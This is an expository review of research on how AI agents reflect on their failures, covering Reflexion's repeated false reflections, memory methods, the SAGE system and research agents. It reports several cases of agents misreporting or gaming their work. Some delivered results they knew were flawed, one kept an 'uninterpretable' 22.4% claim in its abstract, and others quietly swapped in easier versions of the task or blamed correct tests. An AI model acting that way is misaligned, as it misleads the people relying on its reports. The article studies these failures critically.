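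A program compares the environment's responses with those in the original run to determine whether the agent repeated the mistake. Huang and colleagues tested the program on 132 cases where a person and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached the same verdict, and its result matched that verdict in 81.8% of them.

For mistakes that involve a single step, agents avoided the mistake in 48.5% of cases after a fully correct reflection and in 37.3% otherwise. Finding the right steps was not enough, since agents avoided the mistake in 34.6% of cases when the model had located the earlier mistake correctly and in 39.6% when it had not.

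The model located the mistake correctly in 745 cases and also named the right cause in 363 of them. Avoidance averaged 34.6% over all 745, which implies that it was only about 21% in the 382 cases where the model missed the cause. So agents that looked at the right steps but misread them did much worse than agents that looked in the wrong place. Huang and colleagues suggest that knowing where a failure happened, without knowing why, gives an agent nothing useful to do and may mislead it.

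Differences between environments could also account for much of the gap. The figures pool six environments with very different avoidance rates. Even without memory, agents avoided 15.4% of the mistakes in AlfWorld and 57.8% in web shopping. Many of the misdiagnosed cases may have come from AlfWorld, but Huang and colleagues give no breakdown that would show whether they did. Some mistakes may also be both easier to diagnose and easier to avoid.

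The next table shows avoidance rates, in percent, for agents that use Qwen3-32B. The last column gives the best of six memory methods in each environment, so it somewhat overstates how well the methods perform overall.

| Environment | No memory | Reflexion | Best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text adventures | 30.1 | 31.9 | 43.1 |
| AlfWorld | 15.4 | 16.1 | 28.5 |
| Grid navigation | 24.0 | 24.5 | 40.5 |
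| Science experiments | 51.2 | 57.9 | 64.5 |
| Web shopping | 57.8 | 53.7 | 61.2 |
| Travel planning | 33.6 | 35.9 | 39.5 |

Reflexion made little difference except in the science experiments. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in only two of the environments, and it did slightly worse with Reflexion than with no memory in both (30.0% against 31.3% in text adventures, and 16.5% against 18.5% in AlfWorld).

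An agent can also perform better overall while avoiding a particular mistake less often. In grid navigation, ReMem, a method that reasons about which memories to keep, won 33.5% of its games, compared with 4.9% for the agent without memory. But ReMem avoided the target mistake 14.6% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the agent without memory.

### Intervening runs and different tasks

Huang and colleagues also varied how many unrelated records the agent read between the lesson and the test. They give detailed results for text adventures played by Qwen3-32B. One method, EvoTest, rewrites the agent's prompt and retrieves past episodes. When the lesson came from the same run as the test, EvoTest avoided 48.1% of the mistakes if the test followed immediately, and 16.7% if the agent read nine unrelated records first. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents forget early lessons.

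But the agent without memory, which had nothing to forget, also dropped, from 23.3% to 8.3%. So the cases with nine intervening records were probably harder, or the lower scores were due to chance. Percentages like 8.3, 16.7 and 25.0 suggest there were only about a dozen of these cases per method. ReMem stayed nearly level, at 37.0% and 36.4%, so careful selection of memories may help, but a dozen cases is weak evidence.

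When the lessons came from a different game and the test followed immediately, every method with memory had a lower game score than the agent without memory, which made 23.9% of the possible progress. AutoSkill, a method that turns experience into written skills, avoided the target mistake most often (46.2%, compared with 26.7% without memory) but had the lowest score, 17.6%. Learning to avoid the mistake apparently made the agent play worse.

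Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores to reflections that are too specific. They show two reflections on a game called *Detective*. One lists facts such as that the restaurant is a deadly trap and that the player should visit the mayor's home first. The other gives advice such as reading any document the player picks up. Like the note about the lamp on desk 1, the facts about *Detective* don't help elsewhere. The gap in scores narrowed as the agents read more records, perhaps because the extra experience diluted the misplaced advice.

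### False accounts that the agent repeats

A wrong diagnosis does limited harm if the agent corrects it after the next failure. But in *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) found that agents sometimes write the same false account repeatedly. They studied public logs of Reflexion on 134 AlfWorld tasks, with up to 15 trials each. The agent was gpt-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models.

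In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the simulator gave the correct task at the start of every trial.

To find such cases, Dixit and colleagues defined the Reflection Repetition Rate:

*RRR* = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections − 1)

A reflection counts as a near-copy if it scores at least 0.85 out of 1 against an earlier one on a standard measure of text similarity. The rate for a task is the share of reflections that are near-copies, leaving out the first because it has nothing to repeat. If an agent writes five reflections on a task and the last three are near-copies, the rate is 3/4, or 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call a task "frozen" if its rate is at least 0.5, meaning that the agent's memory is frozen, not the simulator.

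A high rate doesn't by itself mean that the reflections are false, because an agent could correctly write "cool the mug before you put it in the machine" after every trial and keep failing to do it. Dixit and colleagues checked the content of the reflections. Of the 50 tasks that needed at least one reflection, 16 were frozen, and the agent named the task's object in none of its 121 reflections on those tasks.

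They also found a strong correlation (0.81) between the repetition rate and the number of trials the agent needed. The agent averaged 7.6 trials on frozen tasks and 1.5 on the others. Some of this correlation comes from how repetition is measured, because an agent that fails ten times has nine chances to repeat itself and one that succeeds after a single reflection has none.

### Did the false memories cause the failures?

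To test this, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen tasks and erased the agent's memory before each trial. The agent solved two of them on the first trial; in the original logs, they have 7 and 8 trials. It still failed the other 14, in up to ten trials each. Task difficulty therefore probably explains much of the correlation, because a task the agent can't do will produce both many failures and many similar notes about them.

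The evidence from the two solved tasks is also weaker than it looks. The original agent had no reflections to read on its first trial either, and it failed, so erasing the notes can't explain why the rerun succeeded on its first trial. But the original agent then kept failing for several trials with its notes, on tasks that look easy in the reruns, which does suggest that the notes did harm.

Dixit and colleagues report that the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten trials, but the same table lists how many trials each task originally took, and 12 of those numbers are below ten. The 16 numbers add up to 121, which is also the number of reflections, so they probably count the failed trials before each success. If so, the original agent solved 12 tasks within ten trials despite its false notes, and the reruns did much worse.

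If that reading is correct, the agent could solve at least some of the 14 "hard" tasks, and something besides memory must have changed between the original runs and the reruns, perhaps the model version. The paper doesn't give enough information to settle this, so the safest comparisons are among the reruns.

### How detailed feedback affects the diagnosis

Dixit and colleagues blame the false accounts on feedback that shows only whether a trial passed or failed, so the agent has to guess which of perhaps 30 steps was wrong. In the Reflexion logs they compared, the share of frozen tasks was 32% in AlfWorld (16 of 50) and 82% in the online shop WebShop (55 of 67), both with pass/fail feedback. It was 17% on HumanEval's programming problems (4 of 23), where unit tests show which case failed.

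In 56% of the WebShop reflections from frozen tasks, the agent described what had happened, for example that it had clicked the wrong item, but did not say which requirement on size, color or price the item violated. This leaves it with little information for choosing the next item.

Dixit and colleagues also list HotpotQA as 46% frozen, with an average repetition rate of 0.059. These figures can't be right under their own definition of "frozen", which requires a repetition rate of at least 0.5. They explain in the text that 46% is the share of questions the agent never answered correctly in seven trials, and that 0.059 is how often it corrected a wrong answer from one trial to the next. Neither number measures repetition, so HotpotQA doesn't belong in the comparison.

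The remaining numbers fit the explanation but don't prove it. Shopping, household chores and programming differ in many ways besides feedback, and with only 23 programming problems, the difference between 17% and 32% could easily be chance. A better test would vary the feedback on the same task. The optimization experiment by Cheng and colleagues comes closer. Its reflections worked better after a judge had named the defect, but defects that a judge can name may also be easier to fix.

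Another way to get better evidence is to let the model run code and tests and read the error logs. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) presents a system that judges why a coding agent failed a benchmark task, and its best version gives GPT-5.2 Codex these abilities. This version's judgments agreed with human judgments almost as well as people agreed with each other (κ of 0.833, compared with 0.929). The judgments were fairly coarse, covering only whether the agent was at fault or the task was defective, for example because of an unreliable test. How much running code helped depended on the model.

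Weaker models tended to attribute failures to the task too often and to defend the agent with plausible arguments. This bias would be especially harmful in a model that writes reflections. After its own bad code causes a failure, it might store the lesson that the tests are broken, and then ignore a later test that correctly fails.

### Extracting the failures by program

Dixit and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, which they call programmatic feedback extraction. A program goes through the record and picks out actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and actions the agent kept repeating. It puts these into the reflection prompt along with the task. For example, if the agent tried to put a mug in the coffee machine and nothing happened, the prompt lists that action and that response. The model must then explain in one sentence why each listed action failed, without inventing its own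 interpretation, and write a new plan.

With this prompt, 134 of 156 reflections on the 16 frozen tasks named the target object (86%, up from 0%), and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent solved 3 of the 16 tasks, compared with 2 in the reruns without memory and 2 when the prompt instead told the model to quote the failed step and name its cause before planning.

The additional task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp, as in the example from Shinn and colleagues. The original agent had kept following a search plan meant for a different room. Once the prompt specified which action had failed, the agent looked for another lamp and succeeded in four trials. This is a good illustration, but solving one extra task out of 16 could be luck.

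It is also unclear whether the extracted failures caused the rise from 0% to 86%. The new prompt restates the task, including the object's name, and tells the model to name exact objects. That alone might stop the agent from writing about tomatoes when the task is about a mug. Dixit and colleagues did not test the prompt wording separately from the extracted failures. They acknowledge that an agent can name the right object and still give the wrong reason for the failure.

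They also tried the method on the four frozen HumanEval problems, where the program extracts the failed test and the type of error. The agent solved two of the four both before and after the change, though not the same two. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems on its first attempt and so wrote no reflections, which counted as a rate of zero. On the other two problems, all 18 new reflections named the type of error, but repetition rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

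### Why an accurate reflection may not solve the task

One of those two problems is to write a function that finds a zero of a polynomial. In its original reflections, the agent wrote nine times that its search did not update the bounds properly. It still failed when given the extracted errors, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to a lack of algorithmic insight that no note about the failure could supply.

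With ordinary Reflexion, a somewhat stronger model, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections on the 16 frozen AlfWorld tasks but solved only two of the tasks. On one of the unsolved tasks, it wrote its reflections as numbered lists of advice and began entering lines from these lists as commands. The simulator returned "Nothing happens" at every step for nine trials in a row.

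According to Jin and colleagues, a repair within a trial succeeds only if the failure is visible, the model can act on it, and the repair lasts until the final answer. An accurate reflection can make the failure visible to the model in the next trial, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can fix it or that the fix will last.

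## Mistaking a flawed design for a badly tuned one

After a failed experiment, an agent can change a parameter value, the code, the metric, the experimental design or the hypothesis, whereas after a failed household chore it can do little except choose different actions. If it changes the wrong part of an experiment, it may waste the next several trials. One such mistake is to keep adjusting parameter values when the experiment has a structural fault, meaning one in the hypothesis, method, design or metric that no choice of values can repair. Agents also make the opposite mistake and abandon a good idea because of a bug.

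### One flat score, five possible causes

Suppose an agent is testing whether a model can find cracked machine parts in photographs. The first version scores 0.60 against a target of 0.90, and three rounds of changes raise the score to 0.68, 0.70 and 0.705. Any of the faults in the table could produce these scores.

| Level | Possible fault | A test for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis | Many cracks are inside the part and don't show in a photograph | See whether skilled inspectors do better with the same photographs |
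| Design | The training photographs come from one factory and the test photographs from another | Test on unused photographs from the first factory |
| Metric | The score rewards tracing a crack's exact outline, but the question is only whether there is a crack | Rescore the same answers as "cracked" or "sound" |
| Code | A bug shrinks every photograph until thin cracks disappear | Look at the images that reach the model |
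| Parameter values | The learning rate is too low | Train at several higher rates |

Only the last is a tuning problem. An agent that writes a single reflection has to pick one of the five from the logs. In *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue that it tends to pick the most obvious symptom that is easy to edit. A parameter is often one number in a settings file. Changing it rarely breaks the program, and the new score is comparable with the old one. A new design requires new code and usually new baselines. Tuning also tends to produce small gains that look like progress, such as the step from 0.70 to 0.705.

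*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 research runs. Eight combinations of model and agent software each attempted the same 100 tasks, which were drawn from published science. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash was working on a controller with six adjustable settings. It tried the default values and 14 random combinations, then kept the best. It didn't try a different kind of controller or tune the competing controller with the same effort, so the comparison is weak evidence about which design is better.

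In another run, the agent had to recover the physical constants behind six sets of data, and its score was the average over the six. One problem scored −12.1, which lowered the average to −2.03. The agent noted this in its log, tried once to improve that problem's score, failed, and concluded that the data were too limited. It then turned to a problem on which it already beat the published result and raised its score there from 0.38 to 0.79, which moved the average to −1.96. Raising the worst score from −12.1 to −11.7 would have improved the average by about the same amount. The agent may have been right about the data, but it had earlier raised that problem's score from −56.5, so one failed attempt was a poor reason to stop.

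### When a bug looks like a bad idea

The clearest example of the opposite mistake is in *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), which gives ten rules for coding agents that do research in mathematics and machine learning. Each rule responds to a failure the researchers had seen. In one case, an agent ran out of memory and concluded that the method it was testing "doesn't scale". When it investigated further, it found that the code was building a large matrix it didn't need. With that fixed, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline.

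Their rule is to treat a crash as a bug rather than as evidence against the idea. For memory errors, they list remedies, such as processing a network's layers one after another. The agent may report a real scaling limit only after these remedies have failed.

A bug that lets the program finish is harder to recognize, because the result looks like a measurement. In another project, an agent was compressing language models by storing their weights with fewer bits. One variant gave a perplexity of 437. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The agent found that the code computed its scaling factors from the original weights instead of the weights as corrected during compression. After the fix, perplexity was 9.22. A score as bad as 437 is suspicious, but a bug that worsens the score by a few percent would look just like a weak method.

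The agent may even have the right explanation in its notes. In an image-restoration task described by Fei and colleagues, a strong pretrained model took 73 seconds to process one image and then hung. The agent, running GLM-5.2, decided that such models were too slow for its GPU and trained weaker ones, which scored slightly below the published result. But it had also written that jobs it had killed earlier were still tying up the GPU, and that the strong model might now work.

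Sometimes, though, an agent is right to abandon a method instead of debugging it further. Zimmer and colleagues gave an agent a method for pruning a language model by choosing which weights to set to zero. The method sometimes failed badly, and they asked the agent to find out why and to fix or replace it. The agent established that the method was mathematically flawed and beyond repair. While looking for the cause, it noticed that pruning weakened some rows of a weight matrix by more than 50% and others by less than 10%. A simple correction for this imbalance reduced perplexity by 18% to 50% across five model sizes. This agent had a mathematical reason to give up on the original method, whereas the agent in the memory case had only a crash as evidence.

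These are selected cases from the people who built the system. They show that both kinds of wrong verdict occur and that an agent can avoid them, but they don't show how much the rules help.

### Why two changes at once make a diagnosis unsafe

If an agent changes two things and the score rises by 5%, the changes may have added 3% and 2%, or one may have added 8% while the other subtracted 3%. If the score falls by 1%, a good idea may have added 3% while a bug subtracted 4%, and the agent will probably discard the idea. An agent that replaces the metric and raises the learning rate in the same trial also can't tell from a better score whether the problem was in the design or the tuning.

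Zimmer and colleagues therefore tell agents to change only one thing per experiment. In one project, an agent was improving Muon, a procedure for updating a language model's weights during training. It found that a new normalization step improved perplexity by about 3%, weight decay (shrinking the weights slightly at each step) improved it by about 2%, and the two together improved it by about 5%. Weight decay is a standard technique that the reference code had left out of Muon. If the agent had added both at once, it could easily have credited its new normalization step with the whole 5%.

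Changing one thing at a time fails when two changes work only together, such as a larger model and the lower learning rate it needs, because each looks useless alone. The remedy is to run all four combinations (neither change, each alone, and both), as the agent did for Muon. Every further change doubles the number of runs, and a new experimental design may require several changes at once, so an agent can't always isolate a structural repair this way.

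The test also has to be large enough. In the pruning project, several extensions had no effect on small models but improved results by 7% to 11% on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Under another of the ten rules, agents may use small runs to catch bugs but not to judge ideas.

### How SAGE chooses what to repair

Ma and colleagues built SAGE, a system that has to consider several causes before it changes anything. It runs on top of AutoResearchClaw, the research agent that weights its stored lessons by age, and goes through five steps after a trial.

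1. It checks whether the trial produced any measurement. If there is none, SAGE repairs the code and runs it again.
2. If there is a measurement but the result is poor, a model proposes three to five rival causes. Each comes with evidence from the record, a proposed fix, and a category: a fault in the method or a fault in the experimental design. The system asks again if all the causes fall into one category or if any cause lacks evidence.
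3. A separate critic, prompted to be skeptical, checks each cause against the evidence, corrects its category if necessary, and scores its severity from 0 to 1. The cause with the highest score becomes the diagnosis.
4. A fixed rule turns the category and score into an action.
5. Another judge decides whether the trial was a valid experiment. If it says yes with a confidence of at least 0.6, SAGE may not drop the hypothesis and revises the method instead.

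The rule in the fourth step is a small table.

| Severity | Fault in the method | Fault in the design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.4 | Accept the result | Accept the result |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | Make a local change, such as a parameter value | Make a local change |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Revise the method and keep the hypothesis | Change the baselines or metrics |
| 0.8 or more | Drop the hypothesis | Rebuild the experimental protocol |

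A fixed rule prevents the model from diagnosing a faulty metric and then going back to adjusting the learning rate. SAGE can drop a hypothesis at most twice per project. When it does, it stores a profile of the failure and rejects new hypotheses that are too similar. If the diagnosis was wrong, the profile steers the agent away from a good idea.

The fifth step protects valid but weak results. A method may work as intended and still improve the score by only 1%, or make it worse, and that is worth reporting. The critic would often have treated such a result as fatal. In the reported runs, the check overrode 11 decisions to drop a hypothesis, and only three such decisions went ahead.

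However, the check does nothing when the judge calls a trial an execution failure, which is when dropping the hypothesis makes the least sense. The three decisions that went ahead were on two topics. For both, Ma and colleagues give the first reason as a "phantom run", and for one they add that it left no usable data. SAGE apparently abandoned those hypotheses because their experiments had not really run, the same mistake as in the out-of-memory case.

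SAGE also has no category for a bug that lets the program finish. In a forecasting project, the code reported scaled errors of 23 and 49, where a naive forecast scores about 1. The cause was a wrong denominator in the error formula. SAGE filed this under faults in the method but still corrected the formula, so a wrong label doesn't always lead to a wrong repair. The compression bug that produced a perplexity of 437 would also have had no matching category.

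The severity score also has a weakness. It combines how bad a cause would be with how well the evidence supports it, so a grave but unlikely cause can outscore a minor one that is almost certain. In practice, the category of fault in effect decided most of the outcome, since winning scores clustered around 0.72 for design faults and between 0.95 and 1.0 for faults in the method or code. When Ma and colleagues moved each threshold by 0.05, none of the 26 decisions about structural faults changed. They acknowledge that this partly reflects how coarse the scores are.

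Ma and colleagues were inspired by "strong inference", a method John Platt described in 1964 in which scientists list rival explanations, then run experiments that can rule some of them out. SAGE lists the explanations, but a model then chooses between them by reading the evidence. The next trial attempts a repair and is not designed to separate the causes. For the cracked parts, SAGE would go straight to a new dataset or method, though looking at the images might have identified the cause quickly.

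### What a stalled score can and can't show

SAGE gives the model that proposes causes several numbers about how the score developed, including its decay and slope. Let *M*<sub>0</sub> be the first score and *M<sub>t</sub>* the score after the *t*-th refinement, with the sign reversed if necessary so that higher is better. The gain from a refinement is *g<sub>t</sub>* = *M<sub>t</sub>* − *M*<sub>*t*−1</sub>. The decay is

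*D* = 1 − *g*<sub>last</sub> / max(*ε*, *g*<sub>first</sub>)

where *g*<sub>first</sub> and *g*<sub>last</sub> are the first and last positive gains, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If no refinement improves the score, *D* is set at 1. The slope is that of the straight line that best fits the refinements:

*S* = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*M<sub>t</sub>* − *M̄*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)<sup>2</sup>

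where *t̄* and *M̄* are the averages of *t* and of the scores, and the sums run from the first refinement to the last.

The scores for the cracked parts were 0.60, 0.68, 0.70 and 0.705, so the gains are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.005. The decay is 1 − 0.005/0.08 = 0.94. For the slope, the three refinements average 0.695, and

*S* = [(−1)(−0.015) + (0)(0.005) + (1)(0.010)] / 2 = 0.0125.

A decay near 1 means the latest gain is tiny compared with the first. A slope of 0.0125 means the score has risen by about 0.0125 per refinement. Even at that pace, the agent would need about 16 more refinements to reach 0.90, and the gains are shrinking.

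The numbers show clearly that progress has stalled, which is a good reason to stop and think. But they depend only on the scores, so they would be the same for all five faults in the table. Ma and colleagues also measure how much the score jumps around, and treat large jumps as a sign of instability rather than a bad hypothesis. That is a reasonable first guess, although a bug or a very small test set can also make scores jump.

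The decay can even miss a stall. If the scores were 0.60, 0.68, 0.68 and 0.68, the only positive gain would be both the first and the last, so the decay would be 0 even though nothing had improved since the first refinement. The slope would also be 0, which does indicate a stall.

In SAGE's own runs, a flat score gave little indication of what was wrong. In a clustering project, the metric stuck at 0.8447, and SAGE changed the design, then the method. In one quantum-computing project, the metric stuck at 0.9784 and stayed there after SAGE changed the design twice, so SAGE turned to the method. In another, the metric stayed at about 211 million, which Ma and colleagues describe as a "sentinel", a placeholder that a program returns when it has no real value. SAGE revised the method three times, though a placeholder is a reason to check the code.

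### Whether better diagnosis explains SAGE's results

Ma and colleagues tested SAGE on 12 research topics, six in machine learning and the others in statistics, quantum computing, biology and physics. SAGE obtained at least one relevant measurement on 11 topics. Without the rival causes and the fixed rule, the same system wrote an ordinary reflection after a failure and obtained a relevant measurement on 5.

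Two of those topics don't belong in the comparison, because the version with ordinary reflections failed on one due to an error in the surrounding software and on the other due to a failed call to the model. Ma and colleagues say they exclude both, but the headline figures still include them. Without them, the result is 9 of 10 against 5 of 10, which is still a sizable difference but could be luck with only ten topics.

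It is also unclear how much of the difference came from diagnosis. On four topics, the version with ordinary reflections never produced a working experiment. One program began with a stray line of prose and crashed, one finished in 0.03 seconds without measuring anything, one only printed its settings, and one left out the models it was supposed to compare. These are coding failures, and SAGE repairs code through a separate path that doesn't depend on rival causes.

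SAGE also made more attempts. Per topic, it logged almost three repair decisions (30 across the 11 topics), while the other version made at most two. Luck in the first draft of the code may also have mattered. On the topic where the other version's program crashed on the stray prose, SAGE's first listed problem was the metric stuck at 0.9784, so SAGE's program was apparently already running.

An ablation comes closer to isolating the effect of the diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the papers from each version out of 10, on a scale designed for research done without human help. Ma and colleagues report only the lowest and highest scores.

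| Version | Range of scores |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 5 to 8 |
| No separate critic | 5 to 7 |
| One cause instead of three to five | 3 to 7 |
| Code repair only | 0 to 6 |

The third row is the most informative because that version keeps the code repair and the fixed rule and removes only the rival causes. Its worst paper was clearly worse than the full system's worst. But a range depends on only two papers, and there are no averages or counts of repair attempts. The first row also doesn't match the scores elsewhere in the paper, where the full system gets 4 on one topic and writes no paper on another. The evidence suggests that considering several causes helps, but doesn't show how much.

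Ma and colleagues also compared SAGE with AI-Scientist-v2, an earlier system that turns an idea into a finished paper, and with plain AutoResearchClaw. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the code, results and paper from 0 to 100 without being told which system had produced them.

| Measure | SAGE | AI-Scientist-v2 | AutoResearchClaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code development | 67.5 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| Code execution | 62.5 | 51.7 | 20.8 |
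| Result analysis | 34.6 | 39.2 | 21.7 |
| Overall | 52.0 | 48.2 | 24.8 |

SAGE's lead over AI-Scientist-v2 is small and comes entirely from the code. SAGE's result analysis is weak and scored slightly lower than AI-Scientist-v2's, though Ma and colleagues consider that difference within the judge's noise. AutoResearchClaw scored low largely because topics without a paper count as zero. Ma and colleagues list finished papers from it on six of the 12 topics, which would put its average for those papers near 50, compared with about 57 for SAGE.

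The scores depend a good deal on which model judges the papers. On the 10-point scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scored SAGE's papers 1.75 points higher than those from the version with ordinary reflections, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 0.92 higher. Three people with doctorates in machine learning also rated the papers on the six machine-learning topics without knowing which system wrote each one. They gave SAGE 5.67 out of 10, AI-Scientist-v2 4.72 and AutoResearchClaw 3.00, so the ranking isn't just a result of using models as judges. The papers are not yet good research. When a model reviewed eight of SAGE's papers by the standards of a major conference, they averaged 2.25 out of 10.

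A project can also produce measurements while the fault remains. In the biology project, SAGE changed the design three times and the score stayed flat. The project ended with real measurements and an unrepaired defect, but it still counts among the 11 successes.

### What agents do after a hypothesis fails

Each SAGE topic involved a few repair decisions. Agents on longer projects have plenty of time to rethink the design, but logs show that they often don't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and further credit for graphics processors. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agent's results as they would conference submissions and rejected both.

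One question was how to detect when new tabular data differ from the data a model was built for. The agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but it tried no others and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the step from a few failed signals to that conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had tested its ideas on data with artificial shifts and used data with real shifts only at the end, to confirm its negative finding.

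The other question was about controlling the personas of language models. The agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from the first method and stopped exploring after five hours. When an early test of its main claim later found no effect, it dropped that claim. David Africa, another reviewer, said that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one."

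These agents spent their six days rejecting ambitious hypotheses after weak tests and then making small changes to what was left, rather than tuning parameters. They reran experiments, added robustness checks and qualified their claims, but they never started over, even though they had good feedback. Model reviewers criticized the hand-picked data and the thin evidence, as the human reviewers later did, and in 15 rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the serious criticisms were mixed in with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

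Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent did better by finding a real dataset with a natural shift, but its experiments were again too small to settle the question. It spent most of its money trying out hypotheses and had little left to scale up the best one.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own answers to them and knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have pushed them toward a negative finding, but nothing forced them to reach it in the first 14 hours.

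Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, saw agents switch to easier versions of an idea. They ran four research ideas through a pipeline of agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude models from 2025, and three failed. One idea was to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a planner that searches possible moves. Training hit a time limit after only 1% of its steps. The agent then rewrote the program around a simpler, standard method and called it "vastly more efficient". The new program could finish, but it left out the planner, which was the point of the experiment.

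In another of the four, the plan called for training on a fixed dataset, but the baseline, a system called Dreamer, has to learn while interacting with its environment. Tuning could not fix this mismatch. The agent ran into an error in its version of Dreamer and simplified the code step by step without finding the cause. When programs crashed, agents also often blamed the imported software libraries and went back to old versions they remembered from training. One agent went on to test its hypothesis even though the baseline was performing 95% below its published level, which made the comparison meaningless.

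Trehan and Chopra saw overreaction too. At first, the pipeline gave each idea a single hypothesis, and even minor coding errors could lead it to replace the whole idea. They then had it prepare several hypotheses in advance, so it could drop one and keep the idea. They didn't measure how much this helped.

In the "frame-lock" case from AutoResearchEval, an agent changed its interpretation but kept everything else. The agent, running Qwen3.7-Max, was studying how batteries lose capacity. It found the published study behind the task, which diagnosed three kinds of degradation by fitting voltage curves. It chose to study how the three depend on operating conditions, and built a physical model to find where one overtakes another. In the model, one kind, the loss of usable lithium, dominated throughout, so there was no crossover. The agent then looked for transitions within that one kind. It never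 went back to the curve fitting, and when it reviewed its own work, it criticized a minor parameter.

Fei and colleagues describe this as answering "a question nobody asked". That criticism is a little harsh, since the agent's instructions gave it an unresolved problem and no method, and the scoring compared its work with the published study. But after the evidence refuted its hypothesis, the agent responded with a smaller hypothesis of the same sort.

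Fei and colleagues had a judging agent read the code, logs, data and report of every run and look for 45 kinds of failure. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts on 50 runs (κ of 0.75), though the researchers consider its labels for shallow reasoning and failure to replan less reliable than the rest. The published percentages imply that frame-lock occurred in roughly a quarter of the runs. Excessive tuning, stopping early and sticking with a dead end together made up only about 3% of all failures found.

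The most common failure, by a small margin, was that the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and delivered the work without fixing it. This happened in 82.5% of the runs. In one run, an agent reported that a simple model for forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent noted that the network had almost certainly not trained properly and that the result was "uninterpretable". Retraining the network would have been easy, but the agent left the 22.4% at the top of its abstract. It had correctly diagnosed a structural fault, and nothing in the system required it to act on the diagnosis. SAGE's fixed rule is meant to impose that requirement, but Ma and colleagues tested it only together with the rival causes, so its own effect is unknown.

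## When a chance result becomes a rule

An agent can choose the right tool and still fail by chance, for example when the best tool available works nine times out of ten. When the agent reflects on such a failure, it will probably look for a mistake anyway, and the lesson it stores may lead later runs to use a worse tool.

Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations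 of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, also found the bias.

Results can still be legitimate evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who draws cards from a deck learns about the deck only if they don't already know its contents. How much an agent should learn from one failure therefore depends on how much it already knows.

### How much one failure should count

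Suppose one tool has succeeded in 216 of 240 runs and another in 144 of 240. Each tool then runs once more, and the first fails while the second succeeds. With a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first run, the estimated rate after *s* successes in *n* runs is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

| Tool | Estimate before | Estimate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
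| First (one more failure) | 217/242 = 0.897 | 217/243 = 0.893 |
| Second (one more success) | 145/242 = 0.599 | 146/243 = 0.601 |

The gap hardly changes. If the second tool's record stayed the same, the first would have to fail 121 times in a row before its estimate fell below the second's. With a short record, one result matters much more. If the first tool had succeeded in two of two runs and the second in one of two, the same two results would leave both estimates at 0.6.

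This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that neither tool's reliability changes. But a failure could mean the first tool is down and will stay down. If the probability of that is *q*, the tool's chance of success on the next run is about 0.893 × (1 − *q*), and switching makes sense only if *q* is above about one third. Because the tool fails about one time in ten anyway, a single failure is weak evidence of an outage unless outages are common.

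### An experiment with assigned luck

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether the lessons agents write lead them to make this mistake. The experiment used 256 invented tasks, or "worlds", such as exporting data or sending invoices. Each had two tools that did the same job at the same cost, and a log of 180 to 365 past runs of each tool. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. As in the example above, one more result could not change which tool had the better record.

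For each task, Nakayashiki scripted four versions of a previous run, in which the agent used either the better or the worse tool and either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. A model read one version and wrote a lesson, following slightly modified versions of ReasoningBank's separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh copy of the model, the reader, then picked which tool to try first on the next run. The reader saw the full log, the result of the previous run and one memory item, either the lesson from that run, the lesson from the version with the opposite result, or an irrelevant fact about the task.

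Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers. Nakayashiki published the protocol, tasks and analysis code before the main run, so the results could not influence the choice of analysis.

The main measure is a difference-in-differences. It takes how much more often readers chose the worse tool after a failure than after a success when they had the matching lesson, and subtracts the same difference for readers with the irrelevant note. Let *W*(*r*, *m*) be the percentage of answers that name the worse tool when the previous run had result *r* and the reader had memory item *m*. Then

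*D* = [*W*(failure, lesson) − *W*(success, lesson)] − [*W*(failure, note) − *W*(success, note)]

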